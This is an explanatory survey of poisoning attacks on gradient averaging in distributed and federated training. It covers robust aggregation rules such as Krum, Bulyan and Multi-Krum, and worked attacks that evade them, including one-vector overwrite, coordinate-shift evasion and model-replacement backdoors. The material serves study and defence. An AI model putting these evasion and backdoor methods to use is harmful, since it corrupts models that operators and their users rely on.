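# Poisoning attacks on the averaged vectors that train neural networks

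## How training averages vectors, and what an attacker can change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them through a long series of small corrections. To make each one, the training program computes a proposed correction from each of many examples, or collects one from each of many machines, and averages them. In a poisoning attack, an attacker who controls some of the examples or machines uses them to shift the average, so that the finished network makes a mistake the attacker chose or never learns its task.

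The American standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how training spread over many machines could succeed when some of them send arbitrary vectors. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank as uses of such distributed training. Training on a single company's computers can also be attacked, since much of the data comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

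### One step of training, on one machine or many

We can write the parameters of a network as one vector $w$ of length $d$. A loss function $Q_i(w)$ measures how badly the network does on example $i$. Its gradient, $\nabla Q_i(w)$, is another vector of length $d$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when one parameter goes up slightly and the others stay fixed. If an entry is positive, raising that parameter makes the answer worse, so training lowers the parameter.

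Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, draws $n$ examples at random, averages their gradients and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla Q_i(w_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, scales them. Suppose a network has two parameters, currently (1, 1). If the average gradient is (3, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the next parameters are (0.7, 0.8). Real training repeats this thousands of times or more, with fresh examples at each step.

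In federated learning the examples stay where they are, on people's phones or in separate hospitals, and only the results of local training travel. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. In each round a server sends the current model $w_t$ to a random selection of participants. Participant $k$, who holds $m_k$ examples, trains that model on them for a while and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server then takes an average weighted by the amount of data, where $m$ is the total over the participants:

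$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_k}{m}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

This is gradient averaging in another form. If each participant takes a single step on all its data, it returns $w_t-\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its local gradient. The weights $m_k/m$ add up to one, so the server gets $w_t-\eta\sum_k (m_k/m)\,g_k$, which is an ordinary gradient step. Participants usually take many more steps to reduce communication. In the experiments in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023), 100 participants split 60,000 images, and each goes through its 600 images five times in batches of ten, which makes 300 local steps per round. Each participant then contributes the difference between its trained model and the one it received, and the server averages those differences.

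In both settings, an *aggregation rule* combines $n$ vectors of length $d$, called *contributions*, into one vector of length $d$. The plain average is the simplest rule, and according to Shejwalkar and colleagues it was the only one that deployed federated systems used in 2021. A *robust rule* is designed to keep its output near the average of the honest contributions when others are corrupt.

The length $d$ is large even for modest networks. One of the test networks of McMahan and colleagues recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has two layers of 200 units and 199,210 parameters in total. The small image networks that Choudhary and colleagues attack have about 320,000 parameters for digits and for pictures of clothing, and 1.7 million for colour photographs. They put large language models at ten billion to a trillion parameters.

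### Bias and honest spread

Call the fraction of contributions under the attacker's control $\varepsilon$. The damage in a single step is the *bias*: the distance between what the aggregation rule returns and the average of the honest contributions. With $f$ for the rule and $S$ for the set of honest contributions,

$$\text{bias} = \Big\|\,f(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}x_i\,\Big\|_2$$

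where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, define bias this way. Choudhary and colleagues instead compare with the average of all $n$ vectors as they stood before the attacker replaced some, which gives slightly different numbers.

How much bias an attacker can cause without standing out depends on how much the honest contributions differ among themselves. Take four honest contributions to the two-parameter network: (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (3, 2). The covariance matrix records how they scatter around it. With $\mu$ for the honest average,

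$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, so the honest spread $\sigma$, the standard deviation, is $\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58$ in each. The off-diagonal 1.5 means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the points scatter most along the rising diagonal, where the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The variance along the falling diagonal is 1. The *largest variance* is the variance in the direction where the contributions vary most. Here it is 4, which is the top eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

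If a hostile fifth participant joins, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If this participant sends (−1, −2), the plain average moves from (3, 2) to (2.2, 1.2), a bias of 1.13. Sending (7, −2) produces the same amount of bias in another direction. The two hostile vectors look equally odd to anyone who checks each coordinate separately, since both lie 4 units, or about 2.5 standard deviations, from the honest average in each coordinate. Along the diagonals, however, (−1, −2) lies 2.8 standard deviations out in the direction where honest vectors vary widely, while (7, −2) lies 5.7 standard deviations out in the direction where they hardly vary. An attacker who wants to pass unnoticed will therefore choose (−1, −2).

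Small shifts in each coordinate can move the whole vector a long way, and the distance grows with the number of coordinates. By Pythagoras' theorem, shifting each of $d$ coordinates by the same amount moves the vector $\sqrt{d}$ times that amount. This factor is 1.4 for two coordinates, 566 for a network of 320,000 parameters, and 100,000 for one of ten billion.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

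Attacks differ first in their goal. In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker wants the model to fail, no matter on which inputs. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that a company might do this to sabotage a competitor's system. NIST classifies these as availability attacks, because they deny users a working service, and expects operators to notice them from ordinary performance figures. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider them a serious matter for deployed systems, partly because they can go undetected for a long time. Both can be right only if the attackers who go undetected settle for a small loss of accuracy.

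A *targeted attack* leaves the model working in general but makes it wrong on inputs the attacker has picked, such as ten particular photographs. A *backdoor attack* makes the model wrong on inputs that contain a trigger pattern. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a certain sticker. For this attack, the attacker has to act twice, once during training to plant the association and again later to put the sticker on a sign. The boundary between targeted and backdoor attacks is a little blurred, since some researchers also speak of a backdoor when the trigger is a natural feature that nobody needs to add, such as a striped wall behind a car.

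Attackers' knowledge varies just as widely. With *full knowledge*, the attacker sees every honest contribution before choosing its own. Fang and colleagues concede that this is rarely realistic in federated learning, where the data are on separate devices, and use it to estimate the worst an attack could do. With *partial knowledge*, the attacker has only the data and models on the machines it controls. Even so, an attacker with 20 machines can first run the honest training procedure on all of them and average the results. If the participants' data are alike, this estimates the typical honest contribution with an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22σ, per coordinate. This pooling requires the machines to communicate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies attacks in which they never do, so each hostile device works from its own data and the global models it has received. In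 either case, the attacker may also know the aggregation rule, which an operator may well publish for transparency.

In a *vector attack*, the attacker directly sets every number in the vector it contributes, as a hostile participant in federated learning can. In a *data attack*, the attacker only supplies examples, perhaps with false labels, and an uncompromised procedure computes the gradients from them. Some vectors can't be produced this way, and how much that limits the attacker is a separate question.

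Much of this literature calls a participant that may send anything *Byzantine*. The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which described unreliable computers as generals trying to reach a common decision with traitors among them. The term covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed data as ordinary causes, and a rule that withstands every possible vector also withstands the vectors these produce.

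$\varepsilon$ has to stay below one half, or the attacker controls the majority. Experiments often assume values that would be unrealistic in large applications. Many set it at 0.2, and Mouri and colleagues point out that this means 200,000 hostile devices in an application with a million participants. Some attacks assume 25%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. They treat 0.1% as a practical figure for data attacks and 0.01% for vector attacks. At these levels, most rounds contain no attacker. If one phone in a thousand is hostile and the server draws 50 per round, about 95 rounds in 100 are free of attackers. High fractions are more plausible when a few dozen companies or hospitals train together, although breaking into several well-guarded institutions is also hard. For training on data from the web,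 Lee and colleagues regard poisoning 1 to 5% of the examples as fairly practical.

Researchers judge an untargeted attack by *test accuracy*, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. On the usual image collections with ten equally common classes, guessing scores 10%, so a model at that level has learned nothing. Targeted and backdoor attacks also need an *attack success rate*, the share of targeted or triggered inputs that get the output the attacker wanted. If a model classifies 930 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limits, the rate is 93%. The attacker also wants test accuracy to stay the same, since a visible drop would reveal the attack. Neither figure can be determined from bias alone. Lee and colleagues, whose defence limits bias, acknowledge that an attack might succeed while barely moving the average at any single step.

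### Why a hostile vector can pass for an honest one

The server could eliminate the bias by dropping every dishonest contribution, but it has no direct way to identify them. Blanchard and colleagues note that nobody receiving a proposed update can check whether its sender computed it correctly from real data, and federated learning is designed to keep that data private. The server can therefore examine only the vectors, and even honest vectors differ, for two reasons. First, each is computed from a different small random sample of examples, so they scatter around the true gradient. Larger batches reduce this scatter; averaging over 100 examples cuts the standard deviation to a tenth of its value for a single example. Second, people type and photograph different things, so no one user's data represent the population. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of federated learning,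 and larger batches don't reduce it.

In the example, the server receives (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (−1, −2). Suppose it even knows that exactly one of them is hostile. If the attacker sent (−1, −2), the honest average is (3, 2). If the attacker sent (5, 4) and (−1, −2) came from an unusual user, the honest average is (1.5, 0.5). A fixed rule returns the same output in both cases because its input is the same. The two averages are 2.12 apart, so that output must be at least 1.06 away from one of them.

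The server can tell which vector the attacker sent only if it has outside information. The largest variance of the honest vectors would be 4 if the attacker sent (−1, −2) and 5.5 if it sent (5, 4), so a server that knew this variance was under 5 could rule out (5, 4). Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows an upper limit on the honest vectors' variance. They note that without one, a few corrupt vectors can make the honest average impossible to recover.

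An attacker who knows the limit can stay within it. In the mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from legitimate behaviour, the hostile participant copies an honest vector and so gives it extra weight. Adding a little noise would hide the duplication. If the fifth participant copies the honest vector (1, 0), the plain average becomes (2.6, 1.6), a bias of 0.57. A rule that discards the vector farthest from that average and averages the rest would remove (5, 4), which is honest, return (2, 1), and raise the bias to 1.41.

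## One vector can overwrite a plain average (2017–2018)

A single hostile participant can set the average to any vector it chooses if it is willing to send a vector that looks unusual. An attacker who imitates an honest participant can shift the average only slightly. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that one attacker can choose the result under any aggregation rule that multiplies the contributions by fixed weights and adds them up, including the plain average and the weighted average of federated learning.

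Write the rule as

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i x_i,$$

where no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. Suppose participant $n$ is hostile, knows the weights and the other vectors, and wants the server to end up with some vector $U$. It sends

$$x_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i x_i\Big).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$, it gets $U$ minus the other participants' weighted contributions. Adding those contributions back leaves exactly $U$. Since $U$ can be any vector, the attacker can move the model in any direction, by any distance, at every step. The server could stop the attack by giving participant $n$ a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which participant is hostile.

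A plain average gives each of the $n$ vectors a weight of $1/n$, so an attacker who wants the average to be $U$ sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other vectors. Suppose nine participants send (1, 2) and the attacker wants the average to be (−1, 0). The ten vectors must then sum to (−10, 0). The nine honest vectors sum to (9, 18), so the attacker sends (−10, 0) − (9, 18) = (−19, −18).

The proof assumes the attacker has full knowledge, but the attack works nearly as well without it. If the attacker has to guess the honest average, the output misses $U$ by nine tenths of the error in the guess. The attack's main weakness is that it needs a very long hostile vector. In the example this vector is about 12 times as long as an honest one, and with 1,000 participants it would have to be more than 1,000 times as long.

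### Crude attacks

Early experiments used attacks that need even less planning. In *sign reversal*, the attacker computes an honest gradient and multiplies it by a negative number. With nine honest participants, a factor of −9 makes the average zero and training stops. A factor of −19 turns an average of (1, 2) into (−1, −2), so every step makes the model worse by about as much as an honest step would have improved it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues tested attackers who know the gradient and send it multiplied by a large negative number in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the published version of the 2017 paper. Training failed with the plain average but still worked with the robust rule they had designed.

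*Gradient ascent* is the equivalent for federated learning. The hostile device flips the sign of the gradient during local training, so that hundreds of small steps raise the loss, and then scales up the result. An attacker with no data can send *large noise*, an independent random number in each coordinate. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 10, one attacker among ten participants moves the average of a million-parameter model by a distance of about 1,000.

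### The first robust rules

Each of these attacks works because the more extreme a value is, the more it moves a plain average. The four honest contributions from earlier, (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), average to (3, 2). A fifth participant who wants to reverse the average to (−3, −2) sends (−27, −18). Statisticians had long known of estimators without this flaw, and between 2017 and 2018 several groups adapted them to gradients.

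The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the five values in each coordinate and takes the middle one. In the first coordinate these are −27, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the median is 2. In the second it is 1. The result would be the same if the attacker had sent −27 million instead of −27. The *trimmed mean* also works on one coordinate at a time. The server picks a fraction $\beta$, drops that share of the values from each end, and averages the rest. With $\beta=0.2$ it drops −27 and 5 from the first coordinate and averages 1, 2 and 4.

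The *geometric median* treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions. Each contribution in effect pulls on this point with the same force, so an attacker gains no extra pull by being far away. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) divides the participants into batches, averages within each batch, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Averaging reduces the noise in honest contributions, but one attacker ruins a whole batch. With 100 participants in 20 batches, the method withstands nine attackers whichever batches they are in, but twenty attackers, one in each batch, would defeat it.

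*Krum*, the rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, returns the received vector with the lowest score. A vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f=\varepsilon n$ is the number of attackers the server prepares for. With five vectors and one attacker, each score covers two neighbours. The honest vectors, in the order above, score 20, 20, 18 and 18, and the attacker's vector scores 2,390. Krum returns the first of the two vectors that score 18, which is (4, 1).

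The restriction to near neighbours prevents one form of collusion between two attackers. Suppose the server instead chose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to *all* the others. Eight honest participants send (1, 2), one attacker sends (−98, −106) and a second sends (−10, −10). The average of all ten is (−10, −10), and the average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server chooses the second attacker's vector. The first attacker's vector is too far from the others to be chosen, but it moves the average to its accomplice's vector. Krum removes this advantage because it ignores the distant vector when it scores the honest ones.

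*Multi-Krum* averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores, so the server discards fewer of the honest workers' vectors. With $m=2$ in the example, it averages (4, 1) and (2, 3).

| Rule | Output in the example | Bias | Most attackers tolerated among 39 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−3, −2) | 7.21 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1.41 | 19 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ in the example | (2.33, 1.33) | 0.94 | 19, if $\beta$ is large enough |
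| Geometric median, no batches | about (2.3, 1.6) | 0.8 | 19 |
| Krum | (4, 1) | 1.41 | 18 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=2$ | (3, 2) | 0 | 18 |

Multi-Krum's perfect result is a coincidence of these numbers. All the robust rules reduce a disastrous error to one about the size of the differences among honest participants.

### What the rules guarantee

The median protects each coordinate because, as long as honest participants form a majority, the middle value lies between two honest values. The trimmed mean gives similar protection if $\beta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, because any hostile value that survives the trimming also lies between two honest values. The server needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ to choose $\beta$, while the median has no parameter to set.

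Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested both rules on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their attackers were mild. They replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8, and then computed their gradients honestly. None of the resulting vectors was extreme, yet the plain average still lost a lot of accuracy:

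| Test accuracy (%) | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 machines hostile | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Image network, 1 of 10 machines hostile | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

The robust rules recovered almost all of the loss for logistic regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, and between 60 and 80% of it for the network. The trimmed mean had an advantage because its setting matched the exact fraction of attackers.

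The theorems of Yin and colleagues cover any fraction of attackers below one half, but the one for the median requires the number of participants to exceed four times the number of parameters, $d$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Neural networks don't meet this condition. A network with a million parameters would need millions of participants, and the experiment had ten. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$.

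Krum's guarantee concerns direction. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\sigma$ the honest spread in each coordinate, so that a typical honest contribution lies $\sigma\sqrt d$ from $g$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points downhill on average if $n>2f+2$ and

$$\eta\,\sigma\sqrt d<\|g\|,\qquad \eta^2=2h+\frac{2f\,\big((f+1)h-f-2\big)}{h-f-2},$$

where $h=n-f$ is the number of honest participants.

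The proof uses the fact that a hostile vector can win only if its score is no higher than any honest vector's. At most $f$ of its $n-f-2$ neighbours are hostile, so at least one is honest, and the low score means this neighbour is close. The winner therefore can't be far from the honest vectors, even if it is hostile.

The condition is hard to meet. With one attacker among ten participants, $\eta$ is 4.8, so the true gradient has to be 4.8 times as long as the typical error of an honest contribution. With three attackers, the factor is 9.1. Larger batches help because they reduce $\sigma$. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and eventually the condition fails and attackers can hide in the noise. The proof shows that training reaches a region where the loss surface is "almost flat", with a gradient no longer than $\eta\sigma\sqrt d$.

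### The room that distance leaves

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), co-written by two of Krum's designers, shows how much an attacker can do within these limits. It starts from the fact that a distance is a single number, so two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in one.

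Suppose each honest contribution is a shared mean $\mu$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The difference between two contributions has variance $2\sigma^2$ per coordinate, so over $d$ coordinates their squared distance is about $2d\sigma^2$ and their distance is about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. When $d$ is large, almost every pair is close to this distance apart because the random variations across coordinates nearly cancel.

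A vector placed exactly at $\mu$ is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, because it has no noise of its own. Its squared distance to each of them is only about $d\sigma^2$. The attacker can spend the difference. If it sends $\mu$ with $\gamma$ added to a single coordinate, the squared distance becomes about $d\sigma^2+\gamma^2$, and this stays within the honest range as long as

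$$d\sigma^2+\gamma^2\le 2d\sigma^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\le\sigma\sqrt d.$$

In a model with a million parameters, an attacker can shift one coordinate of their vector by 1,000σ and still be no farther from the mean than an honest participant. Krum and the geometric median can miss this change because they use distances that combine the differences across all coordinates. Checking that coordinate alone would expose the vector, since honest values there rarely differ from the mean by more than 3σ.

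Attackers who send identical vectors can move them even farther from the honest mean and still have Krum select one, because each vector has the others as neighbours at distance zero. With the largest share of attackers that Krum allows, $n=2f+3$, each score sums the squared distances to the $f+1$ nearest neighbours. For a hostile vector, $f-1$ of these are identical copies and only two are honest, so its score is about $2(\gamma^2+d\sigma^2)$, compared with about $(f+1)\cdot 2d\sigma^2$ for an honest vector. Krum therefore selects a hostile vector up to roughly $\gamma=\sigma\sqrt{fd}$, which is about 4,200σ with 18 attackers and a million parameters.

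In the full attack, the attacker reads all the honest gradients at every step, computes their average, finds the largest $\gamma$ for which the server's rule will still select the malicious vector, and has every hostile participant send that vector. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the attacker may not need to read the honest gradients, since it can estimate the gradient from its own data. They also give a variant that shifts all the coordinates at once, for use against rules that measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate.

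### Why convergence is not enough

This attack is consistent with the proofs for Krum, which show that training approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero and the model stops changing. A loss surface shaped like a single bowl has only one such point, at the bottom, but a neural network's loss surface has many, and some of them correspond to useless models. Honest training usually reaches a good one. An attacker who pushes one parameter far enough can move the model into a region that honest training rarely reaches, and let it converge there.

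*Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) illustrates the situation in three dimensions. Two honest vectors lie in a horizontal plane. Both point towards a deep valley, but they differ in how far left or right they point. The hostile vector runs midway between them, so its distance from each within the plane is small, which leaves room for a large vertical deviation towards a poor valley. Each further dimension in which the honest vectors differ lets the attacker deviate further in its chosen direction.

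To test the attack, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one with a million on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They attacked two rules, Krum and Brute. Krum is a simplified geometric median that returns the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. Brute tries every group of $n-f$ vectors and averages the most compact one. Brute is hardly practical because 57 participants with 27 attackers give $1.4\times10^{16}$ groups, and checking a billion per second would take more than five months for a single training step.

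On MNIST, 27 of 57 participants were hostile, and they attacked only during the first 50 steps. The models trained with Krum and the simplified geometric median were still useless after another 950 steps of entirely honest training, which is good evidence that the attack had moved them to a region that honest gradients don't lead out of. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 participants hostile and the attack running throughout, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at step 1,000, and the simplified geometric median produced no useful model. Brute kept its accuracy in both tests, but it also used larger batches than the other rules, which reduced the noise in the honest gradients and therefore how far a hostile vector could deviate and still be accepted.

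The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 made all three rules fail, including Brute. With fewer attackers (9 of 39), Krum and the simplified geometric median still failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack but learned slowly. The paper states that a single hostile participant can ruin any robust rule then known, but all its experiments use at least five attackers, and those on Krum use at least nine.

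How much computation the attack needs is also open to argument. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui estimate that finding the most harmful acceptable vector to nine decimal places, for a billion-parameter model with 100 participants, takes about $10^{20}$ operations per step. They conclude that rules like Krum may be good enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. But an attacker hardly needs that much precision. The estimate $\gamma\approx\sigma\sqrt d$ requires no search, and even half that value would shift one parameter enormously.

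### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Bulyan*, after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It combines a rule applied to whole vectors with one applied to single coordinates. It needs at least $4f+3$ participants and has two stages.

In the first stage, the server repeatedly runs Krum or another robust rule, each time moving the vector it picks into a selected set, until the set holds $n-2f$ vectors. With $n=39$ participants and $f=9$ attackers, it selects 21. At most nine of these are hostile, so the honest vectors have a majority. In the second stage, the server takes each coordinate separately and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to the median of the selected values, here three of the 21. A hostile value at 1,000σ may get through the first stage because its vector as a whole looks normal. It won't be among the three values closest to the median when at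 least twelve honest values lie within a few σ.

Under the same attack by 9 of 39 participants, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without attackers, the model learned more slowly with Bulyan than with the plain average when batches were very small, but the difference nearly disappeared at 24 images per batch for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10.

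In exchange for this protection, Bulyan tolerates fewer hostile participants than Krum, just under a quarter instead of just under half. It also keeps Krum's condition that the gradient must be large compared with the noise. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), adding a second stage of medians after Krum does not change the constant $\eta$ in that condition.

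### Small errors in every coordinate

Bulyan guarantees that each coordinate of its output differs from an honest participant's value by an amount of order $\sigma$, instead of $\sigma\sqrt d$, a property El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui call strong resilience. This rules out a huge error in a single coordinate, but it allows errors of order $\sigma$ in all $d$ coordinates at once. These can add up to a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt d$, the same total distance as before.

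The bias should at least shrink when there are fewer attackers, and a small example shows how far it can. Ten participants, one of them hostile, send values for a single coordinate. Eight send 0, one sends 9 and one sends −9. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean. If the attacker sent −9, the honest average is 1. If the attacker sent 9, it is −1. The server can't tell which, so no rule can guarantee an error below 1. In both cases the honest standard deviation is 2.83, which makes the unavoidable error 0.35σ. For a general fraction $\varepsilon$, the same construction gives

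$$\text{error in one coordinate}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon.$$

Now let the attacker send −9 in every coordinate, while a different honest participant happens to send the unusual 9 in each. A rule that handles coordinates separately returns 0 everywhere, although the honest average is 1 everywhere. The total bias is

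$$\sqrt{d\cdot\varepsilon\sigma^2}=\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d},$$

leaving out the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. For a network of 320,000 parameters and 10% attackers, the exact formula gives 200σ.

Honest values with such lopsided outliers are a bad case. If the honest values follow a bell curve and 10% of the senders are attackers who all send very low numbers, the median moves by only 0.14σ, to a point with 55.6% of the honest values above it. That reduces the total to 79σ, but it still grows with $\sqrt d$. In Yin and colleagues' error bound for the median, the part due to attackers is likewise proportional to $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$. They also proved a lower bound on the error of any rule under bell-shaped noise, in which the attackers' part is only of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ and does not depend on $d$. They left the gap between the two bounds as an open problem.

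Rules whose guaranteed bound on bias grows with $\sqrt d$ are called *weak*, and they include all the robust rules described so far, even Bulyan. *Strong* rules, whose bound doesn't grow with $d$, have to examine the coordinates together. In the example, this would show that one participant is extreme in every coordinate while each honest one is extreme in only a few.

### Multi-Krum, nine years later

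Practitioners generally preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, though it still had little theory behind it. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui published a proof in 2019 that it converges under assumptions like those for Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Their new result is a limit on its bias that holds for any set of vectors, without assuming that honest participants draw theirs independently from one distribution.

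They measure a rule $F$ by its worst case over all possible vectors and all possible honest groups $S$ of size $n-f$:

$$\kappa^{*}=\sup\frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{total honest variance}}.$$

The total honest variance is the sum of each coordinate's variance within $S$. If each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, this total is $d\sigma^2$, so the bias is at most $\sqrt{\kappa^*}\,\sigma\sqrt d$.

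With 100 participants and ten attackers, Krum's worst-case bias is between 1.09 and 2.56 times $\sigma\sqrt d$, according to formulas from Bareilles and colleagues. For Multi-Krum, which averages $m$ vectors, the range is 0.71 to 1.62 when $m=90$. Krum does badly even when attackers are rare, because it returns a single vector, and a single honest vector already lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean. Averaging removes much of that noise. When attackers are few, Multi-Krum's upper limit falls below Krum's once $m$ exceeds about 17% of the participants.

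No rule can push $\kappa^*$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is the square of the 0, 9 and −9 result. With ten attackers in 100, the worst-case bias is therefore at least $0.35\,\sigma\sqrt d$. In this worst case all the vectors lie on one line, so the largest variance of the honest vectors in any one direction equals their total variance, $d\sigma^2$. When the honest variance is spread evenly over all $d$ directions, the largest variance is only $\sigma^2$, and a rule that uses this can achieve a far smaller bias.

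## Making a model learn a chosen pattern (2018 onwards)

Targeted and backdoor attacks can spare a model's ordinary accuracy because ordinary inputs leave parts of a network idle, and an attacker who steers the average can use those parts. Imagine a single unit that recognises stop signs. It computes a score from three measurements of a picture and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive:

$$\text{score}=2a-b+0\cdot c$$

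Here $a$ measures how octagonal the sign is, $b$ how round it is, and $c$ how much of a yellow sticker it shows. Ordinary signs have no sticker, so a stop sign (1, 0, 0) scores 2 and a speed limit sign (0, 1, 0) scores −1. If an attacker changes the third weight from 0 to −5, neither score changes, so no test on ordinary signs would reveal the attack. But a stop sign with the sticker, (1, 0, 1), now scores −3 instead of 2.

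*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this for simple fully connected networks. The proof alters one layer so that its output stays the same for every ordinary example but changes for each example the attacker has picked. The new output is the one the layer originally gave for a slightly altered copy of that example, which the network already gets wrong. The proof requires the layer's inputs to be linearly independent across all the examples, so a layer that receives 200 numbers can handle at most 200 examples. Real training sets are far larger, so only experiments can show how much ordinary accuracy suffers.

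The attack is also easier near the end of training. The gradient of the ordinary loss is then close to zero, so a small shift in any direction barely raises that loss. Because the model has never learned the attacker's examples, the loss on them still falls steeply in some directions.

### Model replacement

The obvious attack, training on mislabelled examples and submitting the resulting update, usually fails in federated learning because averaging dilutes one participant's update and later rounds erase what remains. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, overcame the dilution by scaling up the update before submitting it.

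Let $u_i$ be the update from participant $i$, meaning its trained model minus the current model $w_t$. The server adds up the $n$ updates it receives and takes the step

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta_s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of participants enrolled and $\eta_s$ is the server's own learning rate. With $\eta_s=N/n$ this is the plain average. The attacker first trains a model $X$ that has both the ordinary skill and the backdoor. To make $w_{t+1}$ equal $X$, participant $n$ has to send

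$$u_n=\frac{N}{\eta_s}(X-w_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_i\;\approx\;\frac{N}{\eta_s}(X-w_t).$$

Blanchard and colleagues used the same formula to show that one vector can determine the result of any weighted average. Here the attacker uses it to make the result a working model. The approximation on the right makes the attack practical because, late in training, the honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel, so the attacker can ignore them.

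Suppose 100 participants are enrolled, ten take part in the round, and the server's learning rate is 1. The scaling factor is then 100. If the current model is (1, 1) and the attacker wants (1.02, 0.97), the attacker multiplies the difference, (0.02, −0.03), by 100 and sends (2, −3). If the nine honest updates add up to (0.3, −0.1), the server divides the total, (2.3, −3.1), by 100 and adds the result to the current model. The new model is (1.023, 0.969), which is nearly the attacker's model. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta_s$ can raise the factor a little each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

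Bagdasaryan and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, with a network of 2.7 million parameters. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with some natural feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them, as birds. One malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. The test was narrow, though, because its 1,000 images were rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs that the attacker had held back.

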